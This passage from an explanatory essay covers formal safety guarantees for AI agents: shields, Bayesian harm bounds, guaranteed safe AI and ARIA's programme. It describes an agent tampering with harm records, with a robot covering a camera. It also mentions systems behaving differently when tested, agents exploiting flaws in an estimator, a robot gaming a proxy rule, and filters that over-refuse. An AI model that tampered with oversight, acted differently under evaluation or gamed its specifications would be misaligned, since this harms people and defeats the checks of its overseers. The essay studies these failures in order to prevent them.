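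These five cells are the *winning region*, and the shield removes every action that could take the robot out of it. At the top of the left column it removes "down", and in rows 2 to 4 of the path it removes "left". Because nobody is standing in row 2, a filter that checked only one step ahead would let the robot onto the ramp and could not stop it afterwards. The person at the bottom might step aside, but the model doesn't guarantee it, so the shield can't rely on it.

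### Why the model must be finite and correct

The backward search may have to examine every state, so it needs a finite number of them. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game for this tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 2 litres per second could flow in for three seconds and fill it.

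The number of states grows quickly with the number of people. A robot and one person on 100 cells have 10,000 combinations of positions, while a robot and ten people have 10²². Designers can use a coarser model with fewer states, as long as it allows for everything that could happen in the real environment. Oh and colleagues instead define their perfect filter on the original task, though their experiments only approximated that filter.

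The guarantee also depends on the model being correct. If the environment does something the model rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won from then on, so the proof does not cover what happens next. If people sometimes walk on the right-hand path but the model leaves them out, the shield will let the robot run into them.

Given its model, a shield blocks as few actions as possible. It removes an action only if that action could make a later violation unavoidable in some environment consistent with the model. A vaguer model is consistent with more environments, so the shield blocks more actions.

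The paper's experiments show that the method works when good models are available. The researchers used exact models to compute shields for two grid worlds in two seconds or less, and the shielded agents never broke the rules. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing how well the agent performed. The agent learned from screen images, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A robot on a real bridge would have to estimate where people are from its sensors, and the proof doesn't cover errors in those estimates.

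### A committee with one correct member

Designers of ethics filters rarely have a model they can assume is correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether we can still limit the risk of an action. They consider a set of theories of the world that all fit the data equally well, where one theory is correct but nobody knows which.

Suppose nine members put the risk of harm from an action at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, which is about a tenth of the true risk if the tenth member is right. As long as one of the ten is right, the highest prediction can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct one.

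Relying on the highest prediction would let one far-fetched theory block almost everything, so Bengio and colleagues take account of how plausible each theory is. They give each theory τ a *prior* probability, and updating it on the data D gives the posterior, P(τ | D). To judge an action x, they then look for a theory that is both plausible and cautious:

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

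Here is an invented example for the parcel robot, which proposes to cross the bridge at dusk without slowing down:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is nearly always empty at dusk | 0.60 | 1% | 0.006 |
| People sometimes cross at dusk | 0.35 | 20% | 0.070 |
| A club meets on the bridge every evening | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

The second theory has the highest product, so the filter estimates the risk at 20%. The average weighted by the posteriors is 12.1%. If the limit were 15%, a filter that used the average would allow the crossing, while the cautious filter would block it.

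### The bound for independent data

The simpler version of the theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The true theory τ* eventually has a higher posterior than any other, and from then on the true risk can't exceed the cautious theory's prediction. Writing h(τ) for the harm that theory τ predicts, the proof takes one line:

$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

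The left inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right one holds because the cautious theory has the highest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If the club theory were true in the example above, the real risk would be 90% and the filter's estimate of 20% would be far too low. More observations would eventually correct the estimate, but the robot might push someone before then.

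### The bound for dependent data

A learning agent's observations aren't independent, because what it has already seen affects where it goes next. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable one, but for any small probability δ, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that its posterior never drops below δ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of this posterior to the price of a share that nobody can expect to make money on. Such a price has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising 20-fold.

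The weaker of the two resulting bounds takes the highest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted harm, and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, this multiplies the product by 20,480, so the bound on the risk will often exceed 100%.

The stronger bound starts by ranking the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, and then uses the highest harm predicted by any theory it has kept. In the bridge example, α = 0.1 keeps the first two theories and gives an estimate of 20%, while α = 0.04 also keeps the club theory and gives 90%. The true risk stays within this estimate with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

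$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\tau^*)$$

where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior. The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so α has to be small enough for the least likely theory that the guarantee should cover.

This bound holds for all actions and all times at once, so the agent can't escape it by searching through more plans, except in the rare cases that δ allows for. But the proof requires exact posteriors. In practice, a neural network would probably have to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit the network's errors.

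Both versions also require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If the designer never considered it, no amount of data can raise its posterior. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. The learner keeps swinging from near-certainty in one theory to near-certainty in the other. So the bound doesn't protect against a kind of harm that none of the ethics filter's theories includes.

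### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each payout varies randomly around that average. If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous. The agent favours arms with high expected reward and can pull up to 25 times per episode.

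Before each pull, a guardrail removed every arm whose estimated risk of explosion was above a threshold C. If no arm was left, the episode ended. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with several guardrails and thresholds:

| How the guardrail estimated risk | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| From the true hidden list | Almost no deaths at strict thresholds, many at C = 10% |
| Average over all theories | No deaths at strict thresholds, many at looser ones, and generally less reward than with the true list |
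| Cautious theory (rule for independent data) | Few deaths, little reward |
| Highest prediction among the theories kept, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, even at loose thresholds |
| Highest prediction among the theories kept, α near 1 | Frequent deaths |

For values of α in between, the guardrail performed much like the simple average, and sometimes had both more deaths and less reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rules work better in practice. Their advantage is the theorem, but with 1,024 possible hidden lists, it guarantees nothing here unless α is below about 0.001. Values that low are close to the end of the range where the guardrail rejects nearly every arm. The rule for independent data had no guarantee in this test, because the agent's choices depended on earlier payouts.

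Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as another open problem. A simple theory can fit all the data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help rule out such theories.

### Small risks that add up

The guardrail that used the true hidden list estimated every risk correctly, yet many episodes still ended in death at C = 10% because the threshold applied to each pull separately. If each of the 25 pulls carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. This is the same arithmetic as for the agent that searched many plans, applied to actions carried out one after another. If each action carries an independent risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one harm is 9.5% over 100 actions and 63% over 1,000. To keep the total for 1,000 actions to 1%, a designer would have to limit each action to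 about 0.001%. A company with 1,000 robots faces the same total risk after each robot has acted once.

The total risk can be lower if the individual risks are linked, as with the evaluator's misses at dusk, but it can never exceed their sum. A filter could therefore add up the risks of the agent's actions, as it could for harm that builds up, and stop the agent at a fixed limit. With a limit of 1% and a risk of 0.1% per action, the agent would get only ten actions.

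A shield avoids this problem within its model, because it removes every action that could lead to a violation. The risk returns if the model might be wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a policy with a proof of safety for n steps and a model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The policy should then stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

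### When harm goes unrecorded

The Bayesian bound relies on records of harm, which an agent might be able to alter. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that make the same predictions except about when the data will show harm. Under the first, the data show harm whenever it has occurred, and under the second, whenever the recording system has registered it. While the system works, both theories predict the same data, so no observation can favour either one.

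Now suppose the parcel robot covers the bridge camera and pushes someone into the river. The record shows no harm. If both theories started at 50%, and this clean record had only a 1% probability under the theory about real harm, that theory's posterior falls to about 1%. The posterior of the theory about recorded harm rises to about 99%, and under that theory, pushing people is harmless as long as the camera is covered. The tampering has produced evidence that makes the filter more likely to allow the next push.

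The filter therefore has to prevent the first act of tampering. Until then, the rule for dependent data very probably keeps both theories if α is small enough. If the designer includes tampering in the definition of harm, the filter can use the theory about real harm to block an attempt to cover the camera, provided it recognises the tampering in advance. If the robot finds a way to disable the camera that looks like ordinary cleaning, the theory may not predict any harm.

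### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues place methods like these in a broader programme called guaranteed safe AI. Such a system has a *world model*, which describes how its actions affect the world, a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

| Component | Shield | Bayesian bound |
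|---|---|---|
| World model | One finite model, assumed correct | Many theories, one of them assumed correct |
| Specification | A rule in temporal logic | An event called "harm" |
| Verifier | Backward search from violations | Highest harm predicted by a plausible theory |
| Guarantee | No violations | Risk per action below a limit, with high probability |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't provide enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

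One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because an agent needs to predict only the events its plan depends on, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every way the plan could hurt someone.

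People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case. The shield for the ramp did this by allowing for the possibility that someone was at the bottom. If the list is long, though, a robot may have no provably safe way to cross a busy bridge.

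Learning the model from data leaves other gaps. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to use, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond* (2026) calls for agents that learn a predictive model together with a simpler, formally checkable version of it. This is a research goal that builds on partial results.

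### From gatekeepers to verified software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach through a £59 million programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), proposed an AI "gatekeeper", close to an ethics filter with a proof attached, that would work out the real-world consequences of an agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits.

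The plan has since changed. The programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also cancelled the programme's machine-learning track and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership said it expected many of the capabilities the track would have developed to arrive soon anyway.

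The first applications are in cybersecurity, where verification has already had some success. In an earlier American defence programme, verified software components on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Ammann's programme also aims to handle systems with continuous or infinite state spaces, which would remove one of the main limits of shields.

This change makes sense for a programme about proofs, because software often has requirements that engineers can state exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from one language to another, where the specification is that both versions do the same thing. They also give the example of a household robot, where the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but they don't define harm. Progress in verified software will make proofs easier to produce, but it won't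 define harm for the robot.

### Which ethical terms can we specify?

A proof shows that a system satisfies a formula, so it is useful for ethics only if the formula captures the moral requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every situation. A filter that gives written principles to a language model is at level 2, and hand-written formal rules for a narrow property are at level 3.

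Some requirements are much closer to a usable formula than others:

| Requirement | What the designer has to define | Could a proof apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter an occupied cell | Positions | Yes, if the sensors are reliable |
| Reach a person in the water within ten steps | An emergency and a deadline | Yes, where a rescue is always possible |
| Never push anyone into the river | What counts as causing a fall | Yes, in a detailed model of the bridge |
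| Never deceive anyone | What the agent and the listener believe | Not with current methods |
| Never harm anyone | Harm, causation and a baseline | Only for a narrower substitute |

The deadline in the second row matters because a shield can enforce only rules whose violation becomes certain at some definite moment. If a robot must help "eventually", it can always put off helping for one more step without breaking the rule. With a ten-step deadline, the shield can work backwards and remove actions that would make the robot arrive too late.

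To prevent deception, a designer might forbid the agent from saying anything it believes to be false. To verify that the agent complies, we would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues say is difficult for systems whose inner workings we don't understand.

Harm is hard to specify formally. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is vague and has disputed borderline cases. A definition also needs a baseline for comparison. Ammann gives the example of limiting how much more likely a bad outcome becomes than if the system did nothing. This works for a robot that pushes someone, but a robot that rolls past a drowning child would also satisfy the specification, because the child is no worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

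Designers can replace a vague term with something measurable, such as physical contact. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes can fail under strong optimisation. If a rule forbids the robot from touching anyone, its nearest unblocked strategy might be to frighten people off the bridge with its horn. A proof that the robot never touches anyone would still be correct, but it wouldn't protect people from the horn.

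The Bayesian approach can also treat the meaning of "harm" as uncertain. Different theories can then include different interpretations, and the filter can be cautious about all the plausible ones. This helps when the designer's instructions are ambiguous and further evidence can show what the designer meant.

The guarantee doesn't resolve moral disagreement. Suppose some people think a delivery robot harms passers-by when it films them, and others think it doesn't. The robot's observations can't show which view is right, so both may remain plausible however much data it collects. A filter that uses the highest prediction of harm would then give the stricter view a veto, while one that uses the average would make the answer depend on the prior weights the designer chose. The theorem also assumes that one of the theories is true, which here means that there is a correct answer about whether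 filming is harmful. Ammann lists how to combine the preferences of the people affected as an open problem, and suggests public deliberation and formal bargaining as possible approaches.
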